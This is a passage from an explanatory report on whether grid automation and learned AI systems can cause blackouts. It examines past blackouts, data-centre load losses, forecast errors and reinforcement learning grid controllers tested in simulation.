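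The investigation doesn't support this account. The cause tree in ENTSO-E's briefing covers voltage limits, generator controls, manually switched reactors and relay settings. Neither the tree nor the briefing's recommendations include an AI or learned system, and Power Magazine's much longer summary doesn't mention one either.

Xiao and colleagues don't say which AI systems they mean, who ran them, or what warning the systems should have given. They cite three works for the blackout but none for the claim that AI failed. Elsewhere in the paper, they cite a 2022 article for the 2025 blackout.

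The paper is also wrong about the trigger. It says the blackout began with the loss of about 15 GW of generation in five seconds, a figure that Spain's prime minister gave on the day. The panel's sequence, published six months before the paper, starts with much smaller losses. About 2 GW disconnected in the three main steps between 12:32:57 and 12:33:18, and the total was a little over 2.5 GW including smaller losses from 12:32:00 onwards. The far larger loss came as the grid collapsed, so it can't have started the collapse.

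Part of their argument holds even if no AI was involved. Operators couldn't see what many small solar installations were doing, and the panel recommends better monitoring of fast oscillations and voltage changes. Spanish companies may well have used learned forecasts that day, since such forecasts are common. But a forecasting model that wasn't built to predict voltage cascades isn't malfunctioning when it misses one. There was good evidence of a failed warning in Ohio, where investigators could name the program, give the time it stopped, and list the alarms operators should have received.

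### What the three blackouts establish

Narrow automation can cause large-scale failures. The clearest case is Chile, where protection equipment triggered a blackout of the whole national grid. In Ohio, software probably caused a blackout by failing to report anything. In Spain, a poorly chosen rule was enough to cause one, even where the equipment followed it correctly.

These cases don't show that automation is bad for grids on balance. Automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage might have limited the 2003 cascade, and both Chile's unfinished defence plan and automatic reactors in Spain would have added protection. The cases also don't show how often automation causes blackouts, because they were chosen for the part it played.

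These blackouts are weaker evidence about learned systems, because investigators traced the failures to conventional automation, namely alarm software, relays and fixed control rules. A system's position would still matter if it were a learned one. A learned system that took over the job of FirstEnergy's alarm software could also leave operators unaware of an emergency, and one that controlled a major line could disconnect it by mistake. These blackouts offer no evidence on whether a learned system would make such errors more or less often than the equipment it replaced.

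| Blackout | Trigger | Role of automation | Other main causes | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 14 August 2003 | Lines touched overgrown trees | Alarm failure hid the problem; zone 3 relays spread it | Poor tree clearance, weak emergency training, MISO's disabled check | Area of 50 million people; 61,800 MW |
| Chile, 25 February 2025 | Unwanted operation of a line's protection | Started the failure | Automatic defence plan not in service | About 19 million people; 11,066 MW |
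| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | Fast voltage rise, then generator disconnections | Fixed power factor worsened the rise; overvoltage relays spread the failure | Too little voltage control, narrow safety margins, manually switched reactors | More than 50 million people; about 31,500 MW |

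## Can many small controllers fail at the same moment?

The N-1 rule prepares operators to lose one large component, but not a thousand small ones that fail together because they share a design, a setting, software or an input. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It can happen even when every device works as its owner intended. If all of them are set to disconnect at a certain voltage, they will all do so when the voltage reaches that level.

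Suppose 1,000 sites use 4 MW each, and each has a 1% chance of disconnecting when lightning strikes a nearby power line. If the sites behave independently, a strike disconnects 10 of them (40 MW) on average, and the chance of losing 30 or more is less than one in a million. Now suppose all the sites share one setting that makes them disconnect together in 1% of strikes. The average loss is still 40 MW, but about 99 strikes in 100 disconnect no sites and the other disconnects all of them, removing 4,000 MW. After 50 strikes, there would probably still have been no disconnections.

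### Virginia, 22 July 2026

Northern Virginia lost nearly that much demand in the summer of 2026. The area has a dense cluster of data centres supplied by the utility Dominion Energy. PJM runs the wider grid, which covers all or part of 13 US states. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's timeline of the event and Dominion's preliminary findings.

At 07:56, a wire on a 230 kV line pulled out of its metal sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. This caused a short circuit, and relays disconnected the line within about 0.05 seconds. Automatic equipment then reconnected the line to test whether the fault had gone, which utilities do routinely because most faults last only a moment. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit and dip in the local voltage, and the relays correctly disconnected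 the line again.

The data centres reacted to the voltage dips. Their uninterruptible power supplies switch to batteries or flywheels within milliseconds when the grid's voltage goes outside set limits, and keep the computers running until backup generators start. According to Dominion's log, 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected at 07:56:33, 24 seconds after the first fault. The remaining load was too light for the network, so voltage rose, and PJM says the high voltage caused more data centres to disconnect. Dominion puts this second drop, of 1,099 MW, at 07:57:40, ten seconds after the last failed attempt to reconnect the line, so the extra dips may also have contributed.

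The two steps add up to more than the total reported by either PJM (about 3,800 MW) or Dominion (3,869 MW), perhaps because some of the first group had returned to the grid before the second left it. The loss was nearly 4% of demand on PJM's grid and 22% of demand in Dominion's zone.

PJM suddenly had about 3,900 MW more generation than it needed, and frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 that NERC allows. To lower the voltage, automatic equipment and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, and operators connected shunt reactors. The data centres' owners moved their load back to the grid within half an hour.

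PJM initially reported no reliability impact, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services. In August, PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* described the impacts as not significant. By November, PJM was calling such events "serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). It was then asking its federal regulator to approve new rules, which gave it a reason to stress the danger. The milder descriptions fit the July measurements better, though the events have been getting bigger.

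### A rule that counted to three

Investigators know more about the cause of a similar event in the same area on 10 July 2024. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces it to a failed lightning arrester on another 230 kV line. Repeated attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds, and the relays cleared each one correctly in less than 0.07 seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of data-centre load, although the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it.

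NERC asked the data centres' owners what had happened. Some of the load had moved to batteries that normally return it to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. But many sites also had a control scheme that counted voltage dips. After three dips within a minute, it typically moved the whole site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load left the grid at that moment and stayed disconnected for hours.

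The counting rule is reasonable for a single building, since three dips in a minute are a fair sign of trouble. The utility's practice of reconnecting a line several times is reasonable too. But together they turned one broken part into the loss of more than a gigawatt, and it seems nobody had checked how the two would interact. Savalia blames the industry's habit of copying standard designs from campus to campus.

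PJM lost about another 1,500 MW in the same zone on 17 February 2025, and Savalia cites NERC's count of two data-centre losses above 1 GW that year. In slides from NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), Dominion describes several events of 500 to 1,700 MW, each affecting 18 to 40 substations.

Dominion also found that some data centres stayed on the grid throughout, regardless of how close they were to the fault, and that sites owned by the same company sometimes reacted differently to similar dips. Design and settings therefore seem to have mattered more than the severity of the fault, and some data centres can evidently already tolerate such dips.

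In 2026 several dips again came shortly before the main loss, so counting schemes may have played a part, but PJM has said only that the sites' voltage ride-through (their ability to stay connected during a disturbance) was the likely cause. In all these events, the devices that disconnected the load followed fixed rules. Many of the sites run AI, but that is no reason to think a learned system made the decision, because the same power supplies would have reacted the same way if the servers had only been storing files.

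### How big would the loss have to be?

A rough way to estimate the danger is to divide the megawatts lost by the rise in frequency, then assume that ratio holds up to an emergency limit. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a September proposal for PJM, would have data centres operate normally up to 61.2 Hz, stay connected for 299 seconds between 61.2 and 61.8 Hz, and be free to disconnect above 61.8 Hz. The 61.2 Hz limit can stand in for the start of an emergency, and the 61.8 Hz limit for the start of a severe one.

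The starting frequency was probably close to 60 Hz in both events, though it isn't given in the 2026 slides. The 2026 calculation also depends on how much load had dropped when frequency peaked. PJM's data show the full drop by 07:56:45, but in Dominion's log the second step comes almost a minute later. If Dominion's times are right, only the first 2,970 MW contributed to the peak.

| | July 2024 | July 2026, full loss | July 2026, first step only |
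|---|---|---|---|
| Load lost | 1,500 MW | 3,800 MW | 2,970 MW |
| Frequency rise | 0.047 Hz | 0.092 Hz | 0.092 Hz |
| Loss per 1 Hz of rise | 32,000 MW | 41,000 MW | 32,000 MW |
| Loss needed to reach 61.2 Hz | 38,000 MW | 50,000 MW | 39,000 MW |
| Loss needed to reach 61.8 Hz | 57,000 MW | 74,000 MW | 58,000 MW |

Reaching the lower limit would take a loss 10 to 13 times as large as the one in July 2026. PJM says it serves about 10 GW of large computing sites today. If all of them left at once, the straight-line estimate puts the frequency at only 60.24 to 60.31 Hz. But PJM forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030, which would bring the total close to the lower estimates in the table.

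The true relationship isn't a straight line, and the table's errors go in both directions. Governors usually don't respond to frequency deviations smaller than about 0.036 Hz, so they had barely begun to act at the 2024 peak. They would do more in a larger event, which would make the grid sturdier than the table suggests. But power plants can't help any further once they have turned down to their minimum output. Inertia also varies with the hour and season.

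The figures apply only to the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that PJM shares with most of eastern North America. Texas has its own, much smaller grid, and ERCOT's engineers calculated in 2025 that that grid could safely lose only about 2,600 MW of such load at once.

Voltage will probably become a problem well before frequency does. The 2024 event moved frequency only 4% of the way from 60 to 61.2 Hz, but local voltage reached 1.07 times its nominal value, 70% of the way to 1.1, the top of the normal range in PJM's proposal. The voltage rise is concentrated around the sites that disconnected, and it can trigger further disconnections that raise voltage again, as happened in Spain in 2025. PJM's account of the second step in July 2026 describes one round of this cycle, though Virginia had enough equipment to bring the voltage down.

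The load also has to come back, and if thousands of megawatts returned within seconds, frequency would fall instead of rising. By the same linear estimate, a sudden return of 16 to 21 GW would lower it to 59.5 Hz, where load shedding begins. NERC's review therefore recommends agreed limits on how fast large sites reconnect.

### It has already blacked out a state

South Australia lost power on 28 September 2016 from a cause similar to the counting scheme in Virginia. Storms with tornadoes damaged transmission lines and produced six voltage dips in about two minutes. Many of the state's wind turbines had a preset limit on how many dips they would ride through in a short period. The Australian Energy Market Operator's final report (2017) found that nine wind farms reached their limits and cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. The operator hadn't known about the setting.

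Extra power then rushed in from neighbouring Victoria and overloaded the connection between the states, which protective equipment disconnected. Frequency in South Australia fell by about 6 Hz per second, too fast for load shedding to work, and about 850,000 customers lost power. The operator's modelling indicated that the state would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept up their output, so the shared setting was a cause of the blackout, along with the storm. The event is probably the best evidence that common-cause failure among fairly small machines can black out a whole region.

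The Blue Cut fire in California had a milder outcome six weeks earlier, on 16 August 2016. Smoke and flames near transmission lines caused a series of short circuits, the worst of which led to the loss of nearly 1,200 MW of solar power. A joint investigation by NERC and its western regional body (2017) attributed about 700 MW of this to inverters, the electronics that convert a solar panel's output to alternating current. The short circuit had briefly distorted the shape of the voltage wave. Some inverters calculated the frequency from a very short stretch of that wave, got a value below 57 Hz, and disconnected at once, although the actual frequency never fell below about 59.87 Hz. Much of the remaining loss came from inverters that stopped producing when voltage dipped, as they were set to do.

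In this case the shared flaw was in how the inverters measured frequency, so a survey of thresholds alone could easily have missed it. The simple remedy was a short delay before disconnecting, which gives an inverter time to measure the frequency again.

German engineers found a similar problem before it did any harm. From the mid-2000s, German rules required small solar systems to disconnect immediately if grid frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, a sign of surplus power. This made sense when there were few panels. But continental Europe's fast reserves must be able to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, and by 2011 the systems with this setting could produce several times that much. A modest surplus on a sunny day could have disconnected them all at once and caused a severe shortage.

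In 2012 the government ordered changes to about 315,000 of the larger systems. Newer systems reduce their output gradually as frequency rises, while many older ones received different disconnection thresholds. The different thresholds keep the systems from all disconnecting at the same moment, though they don't make any single system more reliable.

### What about home batteries and car chargers?

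A virtual power plant is a group of home batteries, car chargers or other small devices that a company controls together, as if they were one power station. To match the July 2026 loss, about 540,000 cars charging at 7 kW would have to stop at once. Fewer batteries would be needed, because a 5 kW battery that switches from charging to discharging changes the balance of supply and demand by 10 kW. About 46,000 of them, a large but plausible fleet for one company, could match the 456 MW that South Australia's wind farms lost.

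The devices also need a common trigger to fail together. A voltage dip affects one area, which limits how many data centres a single line fault can disconnect. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a grid, so the German setting could have acted nationwide. A software command can reach every device a company controls, even when nothing is wrong with the grid. In 2015 the manufacturer Enphase remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small solar inverters in Hawaii in a single day, according to *IEEE Spectrum*. The change was meant to help the inverters stay connected during grid disturbances, but a bad setting could have spread just as quickly.

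Timers can also make many devices act at once. If cheap electricity starts at midnight, every charger with a timer may switch on then. Britain's rules for smart chargers require a random delay, of up to ten minutes by default, so that the load rises gradually. Companies can also send an update to a small group of devices first and wait before sending it to the rest. Both precautions are fairly easy to take, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

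Learned systems could add a new kind of shared input. If one price forecast determines when 100,000 batteries charge, an error in it affects all of them, and rival companies that use the same forecast could make the same mistake at the same time. This risk is plausible, but no well-documented blackout seems to have begun this way. The evidence for it comes mostly from simulations and from older devices with fixed rules.

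### Two simulations that disagree

The best-known simulations of sudden changes in household demand model deliberate attacks, but they still give some idea of how large a change a grid can withstand. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Saleh Soltan, Prateek Mittal and Vincent Poor modelled a sudden 1% increase in demand on the Polish grid at a busy time. In the simulation, the increase started a cascade of line failures that cut off 86% of the load.

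Bing Huang, Alvaro Cardenas and Ross Baldick replied a year later in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They argued that the earlier work had left out important grid protections, and they added these to a model of a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. In this model, large swings in demand could still cause load shedding or split the grid into separate parts, but a blackout of the whole system was very hard to produce.

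The reply is more convincing about the typical outcome, because load shedding is designed to stop such a collapse. The Virginia event also fits the reply better, since the grid easily absorbed a loss of probably around 1% of demand on the Eastern Interconnection. The comparison is imperfect because a drop in demand relieves overloaded lines, while an increase makes them worse. Load shedding can also be too slow, as it was in South Australia. A malfunction seems much more likely to cause a partial outage than a total one, except on a small or weakly connected grid.

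### The rules for data centres in December 2026

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert at its highest level. It listed seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' protection settings, studying what would happen if many sites disconnected at the same time, and installing recorders to capture how the sites behave. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but they face no penalty for leaving the actions undone.

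On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to write mandatory ones. The order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), gave NERC until 31 December to submit the first set and until 1 March 2027 to submit a plan for the next. In October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that NERC's draft applied to computing sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

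The first standards cover connection requirements and the data planners need. They don't set a minimum for riding through voltage or frequency disturbances, which was the weakness in Virginia. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027.

Texas has moved faster. Its utility commission approved a ride-through rule on 9 July that took effect on 1 August. The rule requires large computing sites to stay connected through specified voltage dips and return to at least 90% of their previous consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. ERCOT's draft also barred sites from disconnecting merely because they had counted a certain number of dips. But one part of the rule won't be fully enforced until 2028. The rule also exempts sites that were operating or had approval to connect by 14 November 2025, and some that had already signed contracts, so much of the equipment that caused the concern can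 keep its old settings.

PJM's own proposal, filed with FERC on 16 November, would cover existing sites too. They would normally have a year to comply after the rule's proposed start on 16 January 2027. PJM says the requirements would have reduced the effects of the July event if data centres had followed them. That seems likely, since staying connected through brief dips would have prevented most of the first loss and the voltage rise that followed. Some of the work may be cheap. In slides from NERC's February conference, Schneider Electric, which makes backup power supplies, describes a software update that keeps its existing units on the grid through more dips and restores their load faster. Savalia warns that other equipment can't meet such requirements without years of redesign.

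All these rules use the size of a single site to decide who has to comply. A company that controls 50,000 home batteries could move as much power as several large data centres, yet each home would be far below the 50 MW threshold.

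## Could a wrong AI forecast or recommendation black out a region?

A wrong forecast or recommendation probably couldn't black out a region on its own, because people or ordinary scheduling software have to act on it first, often hours later. That leaves some time to correct a mistake. But if many power plants fail on the same day, the spare capacity that would normally absorb a bad forecast may already be in use.

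### What learned systems do in control rooms

Forecasting is the most established use of AI in power grids. Utilities use deep learning to forecast demand and weather, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of the trade publication's recent reporting. Grid companies also use it to forecast wind and solar output.

In August 2025 ERCOT described two of its own machine-learning forecasting tools. One predicts how much energy the batteries on the Texas grid will hold, and the other predicts how much electricity large flexible customers will use. Both update every hour, forecast up to a week ahead, and average the results of seven kinds of model. Staff view the forecasts in an internal web tool and decide how to respond.

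ERCOT was also developing an anomaly detector to find the bad input data behind strange electricity prices. The same data feeds the program that sets power plants' output, so errors in it can affect real equipment. ERCOT's existing rule-based checks are slow, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. A learned detector would be an improvement even if it missed some of them, unless staff stopped checking for themselves.

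PJM has abandoned several of its AI experiments. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning forecast of the power flowing between PJM and its neighbours. The forecast did very well on some connections, but PJM had no staff to maintain it. Another tool could show a storm disrupting demand as it crossed the region, but the results gave operators no guidance.

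| Use | Status | Who or what acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Demand, wind and solar forecasts | Routine | Scheduling software and staff, who choose which plants to start |
| Battery and flexible-load forecasts | In use at ERCOT in 2025 | Staff |
| Detecting bad market data | In development at ERCOT in 2025 | Staff, who investigate and correct the data |
| Screening for dangerous equipment losses | Proposed | Operators |
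| Advice during emergencies | Research | Operators |

Demand forecasts affect the equipment most directly, because scheduling software uses them to select which plants will run the next day.

This list is probably incomplete, since utilities don't have to publish what they use. On 17 September 2026 New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies to list all their uses of AI within 60 days. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that they must then file updates twice a year, and quotes a state official who called a possible AI failure or misconfiguration "a new risk category". The order only began the inquiry and contains no findings about failures, although *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) calls it an audit. Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that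 it uses AI for customer service, inspections, mapping and spotting equipment problems early, none of which involves running the grid.

Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, asked for a similar review in October. He said the state's utilities certainly use AI but that the extent isn't public, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026).

### From a bad forecast to a power cut

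Grid companies choose most of the next day's power plants in advance, because a large steam plant can take many hours to start. TVA (2023), the federal utility that supplies Tennessee and parts of neighbouring states, says its 10-day forecast influences its day-ahead purchases and which of its plants run. If the forecast is too low, some plants that the grid will need won't have been started.

Operators schedule reserves beyond the forecast demand and compare the forecast with actual demand throughout the day. When demand exceeds the forecast, they start plants that can come online quickly, buy power from neighbours, and call on customers who have agreed to use less in an emergency. They order load shedding only if these measures fall short.

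A forecast error also develops much more slowly than the loss of a plant. If demand climbs 10 GW above the forecast over three hours, the gap grows by about 56 MW a minute. Automatic generation control can keep up with that as long as it has reserves.

Suppose demand on a large grid will peak at 100 GW. The operator schedules enough plants to meet the forecast plus 5 GW of reserves. In an emergency it can find another 8 GW: 4 GW from plants that take several hours to start, 2 GW from neighbours and 2 GW from customers. It also keeps 2 GW in reserve at all times, in case its largest plant fails. The load it has to shed, in gigawatts, is

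$$L = E + G - (R + X - M)$$

where $E$ is the shortfall in the forecast, $G$ is the capacity of the failed plants, $R$ is the scheduled reserve, $X$ is the emergency supply and $M$ is the minimum reserve. If $L$ is zero or negative, nobody loses power. Here $R + X - M$ is 5 + 8 − 2 = 11 GW, so the operator can cope with any combination of forecast error and plant failures up to 11 GW.

| Forecast | No plants fail | 6 GW of plants fail |
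|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Normal operation | 6 GW to cover: higher costs |
| 3% too low | 3 GW to cover: higher costs | 9 GW to cover: emergency measures, no outages |
| 10% too low | 10 GW to cover: emergency measures, no outages | 16 GW to cover: 5 GW of load shedding |

The operator also has to notice the error in time. If it notices too late to start the slower plants, $X$ falls to 4 GW and the limit falls from 11 GW to 7 GW. Even the 3% error then leads to 2 GW of load shedding on the day when plants fail. If the neighbours are short of power too, the operator has to shed 4 GW.

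Shedding 5 GW is serious, but it isn't a collapse, because 95% of demand still has power and operators can rotate the outages. A collapse would require something else to go wrong. For example, operators might delay shedding load, use up the last 2 GW of reserve, and then lose a large plant with nothing left to replace it. Frequency would fall, and the grid would depend on automatic load shedding.

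Texas came close to a grid collapse in February 2021, when frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, relays could have started disconnecting power plants. Operators prevented a collapse by shedding up to 20,000 MW of load. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days, according to FERC and NERC's *Inquiry into Bulk-Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023), which cites estimates of 200 to 800 deaths. Frozen equipment and fuel shortages were the main causes, but the case shows how deadly even controlled outages can be.

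### Winter Storm Elliott, December 2022

During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, bad forecasts coincided with power plant failures across much of the eastern United States. The National Weather Service warned of the severe cold more than a week ahead, on 14 December, but FERC and NERC found that most of the worst-affected grid operators still significantly underestimated their peak demand.

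The consultancy ScottMadden puts the error at around 10% for Duke Energy Carolinas and 8,000 MW for PJM, or about 6% of the peak PJM had expected that winter. Many operators aim to keep errors to about 3% or less. PJM had missed that target on only one day between 1 and 23 December, so its average error would have given little warning.

Meanwhile, power plants were freezing, breaking down or running out of fuel. At the worst point, 90,500 MW of generation had failed since the storm began, equal to 13% of the capacity expected that winter in the US part of the Eastern Interconnection. Six utilities had to shed more than 5,400 MW of load in total, though not all at once. It was the largest ordered load shedding in that grid's history.

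TVA's customers were hit hardest, with nearly eight hours of load shedding over two days and about 3,000 MW cut at the peak. Duke's two utilities in the Carolinas cut a combined 1,900 MW at their peaks, Power Magazine reports. Two smaller utilities in South Carolina, Santee Cooper and Dominion Energy South Carolina, each cut less than 100 MW for 15 minutes or less. The sixth utility, LG&E/KU in Kentucky, had never before had to shed load in an energy emergency.

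PJM avoided load shedding largely because it had spare capacity, even though about 46,000 MW of its plants, or 24% of its fleet, were out of action on the morning of 24 December. In its plan for an extreme winter, PJM had expected to have 9,318 MW left over. Southern Company, which also avoided load shedding, had expected 8,297 MW. TVA had expected to be 1,284 MW short, with about 1,600 MW of demand reductions to cover the gap. A FERC commissioner pointed out, in remarks reported by Utility Dive, that NERC had nevertheless rated TVA and Duke as no more than a low risk for load shedding that winter.

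PJM also cut exports to protect itself, which left its neighbours with less power. The Kentucky Public Service Commission (2023) lists reduced imports among the causes of LG&E/KU's outages, along with plant failures and the withdrawal of reserves that utilities in the area share. It traces the lost imports and reserves to plant failures and rising demand in PJM and TVA. PJM's low forecast may therefore have contributed to outages outside its own territory. Emergency demand cuts can also fall short of what operators expect. PJM first estimated that its customers had cut demand by 7,400 MW, but later found that the cut was about 3,500 MW.

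The strongest case that accurate forecasts would have prevented outages is Duke Energy Carolinas, where the 10% forecast error was well above the 1,000 MW it had to cut. With a better forecast, it could have scheduled more plants and bought more power in advance. But some of those plants might have failed too, since nearly 80% of the generators that froze did so at temperatures they were supposed to withstand. The forecasts probably contributed to the outages in the Carolinas, while the evidence for Kentucky points more to failed plants and lost imports.

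Elliott isn't good evidence about AI, however. According to FERC and NERC, TVA planned for the season with 24 regressions, apparently one for each hour of the day, fitted to three years of temperature and demand data. Engineers can read a linear regression's coefficients, and utilities used the method long before anyone worried about AI, although ERCOT counts it as machine learning and it does learn from data. TVA's regressions also estimated winter peaks, whereas the damaging errors were in forecasts made only days ahead. Walter and colleagues write that PJM has used forms of AI "for some time", so learned models may have contributed to some of those forecasts.

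Poor demand forecasts are an old problem. Utility Dive reports that FERC and NERC staff found them in all of the last five major cold-weather events. Elliott is much better evidence of what happens after a large forecasting error, whatever kind of model produced it.

### Why learned forecasts can miss together

Besides having few extreme days to learn from, a decision tree can never predict demand higher than the highest in its records, because it forecasts by averaging past cases that resemble the present one. ERCOT normally averages seven methods, most of which use such trees. It adds a neural network for some extreme weather, perhaps for this reason. Simple regression may extend a straight line into severe cold, while actual demand rises faster because heat pumps switch on their electric backup heaters.

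Averaging several models helps only if their errors differ. If $n$ models each have a typical error of $\sigma$, and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

$$\sigma_{\text{avg}} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging the forecasts of seven models cuts the typical error by 62% if their errors are unrelated ($\rho$ = 0), but by only 9% if the correlation is 0.8. Models trained on the same few winters and using the same weather forecast could easily have highly correlated errors on an unusual day.

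The same applies to neighbouring utilities. If they all rely on similar weather forecasts, they may all schedule too few plants on the same day, leaving none with power to sell. In the worked example, $E$ and $X$ would get worse together.

Recent research on weather forecasting gives this concern some support. Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared leading AI models with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, the AI models had larger errors at nearly all forecast lengths. They tended to underestimate temperatures in record heat and overestimate them in record cold, and the errors grew as the records became more extreme. Either error would lead a utility to underestimate demand for cooling or heating.

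*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), by Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues, directly tested whether a weather model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. The team trained one version of a model on all storms and another without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above. The two were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the second could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When the team removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some of its skill there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A utility might therefore reduce its risk by training its forecasting models on severe weather from other regions as well as its own.

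Learned models can also improve forecasts, and better forecasts prevent shortages. The European centre began running a learned model operationally in February 2025 and reported that it beat the physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. In the worked example, reducing the forecast error from 10% to 6% on the day when plants fail would cut load shedding from 5 GW to 1 GW. The sensible choice for now is probably to use learned forecasts alongside physics-based ones, and to schedule extra reserves when they disagree or when the weather is outside the historical range.

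A model can also become less accurate when customers' electricity use changes. During the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, PJM's weekday peak demand was 10.4% lower on average, according to Walter and colleagues. A model trained on earlier years would have forecast too much demand, which wastes money but doesn't cause outages. Fast growth in demand from data centres could make a model forecast too little. Walter and colleagues warn that accuracy can decline gradually, which makes it hard to know when to retrain a model or switch to a backup.

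### Wrong advice and missed warnings

Operators can see a forecast error as soon as actual demand differs from the forecast, but wrong advice may look reasonable until someone acts on it. Much of the research on AI advice concerns contingency analysis (the N-1 check), in which software simulates the loss of each major component.

A learned system could help choose which losses to simulate. ERCOT writes that a related set of calculations takes so much computing that it has to limit its real-time studies, and that machine learning might let it run more. A false alarm would lead to one unnecessary simulation, but a missed danger could leave operators without a warning and falsely reassured, as FirstEnergy's failed alarms did in 2003. It would be safer to use the learned system only to add cases to a standard list, never to remove them.

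A learned system could also recommend how to keep a dangerous case from becoming a cascade. Suppose a system trained on cases where every line was in service advises moving 200 MW onto a route that has only 100 MW of capacity left because a line is out for maintenance. An operator who followed the advice could overload the route and start a cascade.

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot test of a tool of this kind in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The tool, called ACAT, used a neural network and a search procedure to suggest actions such as redistributing power or shedding load. It was at an early stage of development and had been trained on only one grid with a fixed layout. Over three days, a single participant worked on each of seven simulated emergencies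 twice, once with ACAT's advice and once without. The researchers measured the participant's heart rate variability, which tends to fall as mental effort rises.

They could compare effort in six of the seven emergencies. Effort was higher with the advice in three of them, including the hardest one, in which the grid was at risk of a blackout. A fourth showed the same pattern on some measures, a fifth gave mixed results, and effort was clearly higher without the advice in only one. The pilot had one participant, so its results justify little more than a larger experiment. But they do suggest that advice can add to an operator's work, because a careful operator has to both understand the problem and check the suggested solution. The pilot wasn't designed to measure how often operators follow wrong advice, which matters more for the risk of a blackout.

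PJM considered a similar tool after a windstorm in 2022. With 16 transmission lines or other components out of service, PJM had told the utility American Electric Power to shed load in advance because of the risk of a cascade. PJM's usual procedures handle one overload at a time. Researchers later developed a method that calculates how much load to shed for several overloads together and uses machine learning to suggest which local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but Walter and colleagues report that PJM staff still thought an operator should verify each plan before sending it to a utility.

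An operator can do this by running the plan through a conventional simulator, which calculates the power flows from physics and doesn't depend on the learned system. The check works only if the simulator's model of the grid is up to date, and MISO's was not on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout. The check also takes time. Under the manual in the ACAT experiment, operators had 15 minutes to correct a dangerously low voltage, which could be tight if the first plan failed the check and they had to find another.

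## What happens when a learned controller acts on the grid directly?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated grids, where learned controllers do well on small networks and often fail on larger ones. No operator of a large transmission grid has publicly said that it lets a learned system switch lines or disconnect customers without a person approving each action. Learned systems have closed-loop control of some smaller equipment, such as batteries and gas turbines. The harm they could do depends mainly on how many megawatts that equipment can add to the grid or remove from it.

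### How a controller learns to run a grid

Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program acts on a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually favours actions that led to a higher total reward. Researchers train it in a simulator because an untrained controller causes many blackouts before it improves.

The usual simulator is Grid2Op, built by the French grid operator RTE. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, describe a set of standard tasks that run on it. Every five simulated minutes, the controller observes each generator's output, the demand, the flow on each line and which lines are out of service. In some tasks it can switch lines on or off, or rearrange the connections inside a substation so that power takes another route. In others it changes the generators' output or charges and discharges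 batteries. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The first term rewards keeping the grid running. The second rewards spare capacity on the lines and penalises overloads, and the third penalises wasted energy and costly changes to generators' output. The researchers choose the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$.

If a line stays overloaded for more than about ten minutes, the simulator disconnects it, which can start a cascade. The episode ends when the grid can no longer meet demand or splits into separate parts. A real grid would shed some load at that point and might well survive, so a failed episode doesn't always mean a regional blackout.

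### Results on simulated grids

RTE and its partners ran the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions between 2019 and 2023. Reinforcement learning gave the best results in the first one, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) analyses the much harder 2020 round, which attracted over 300 participants.

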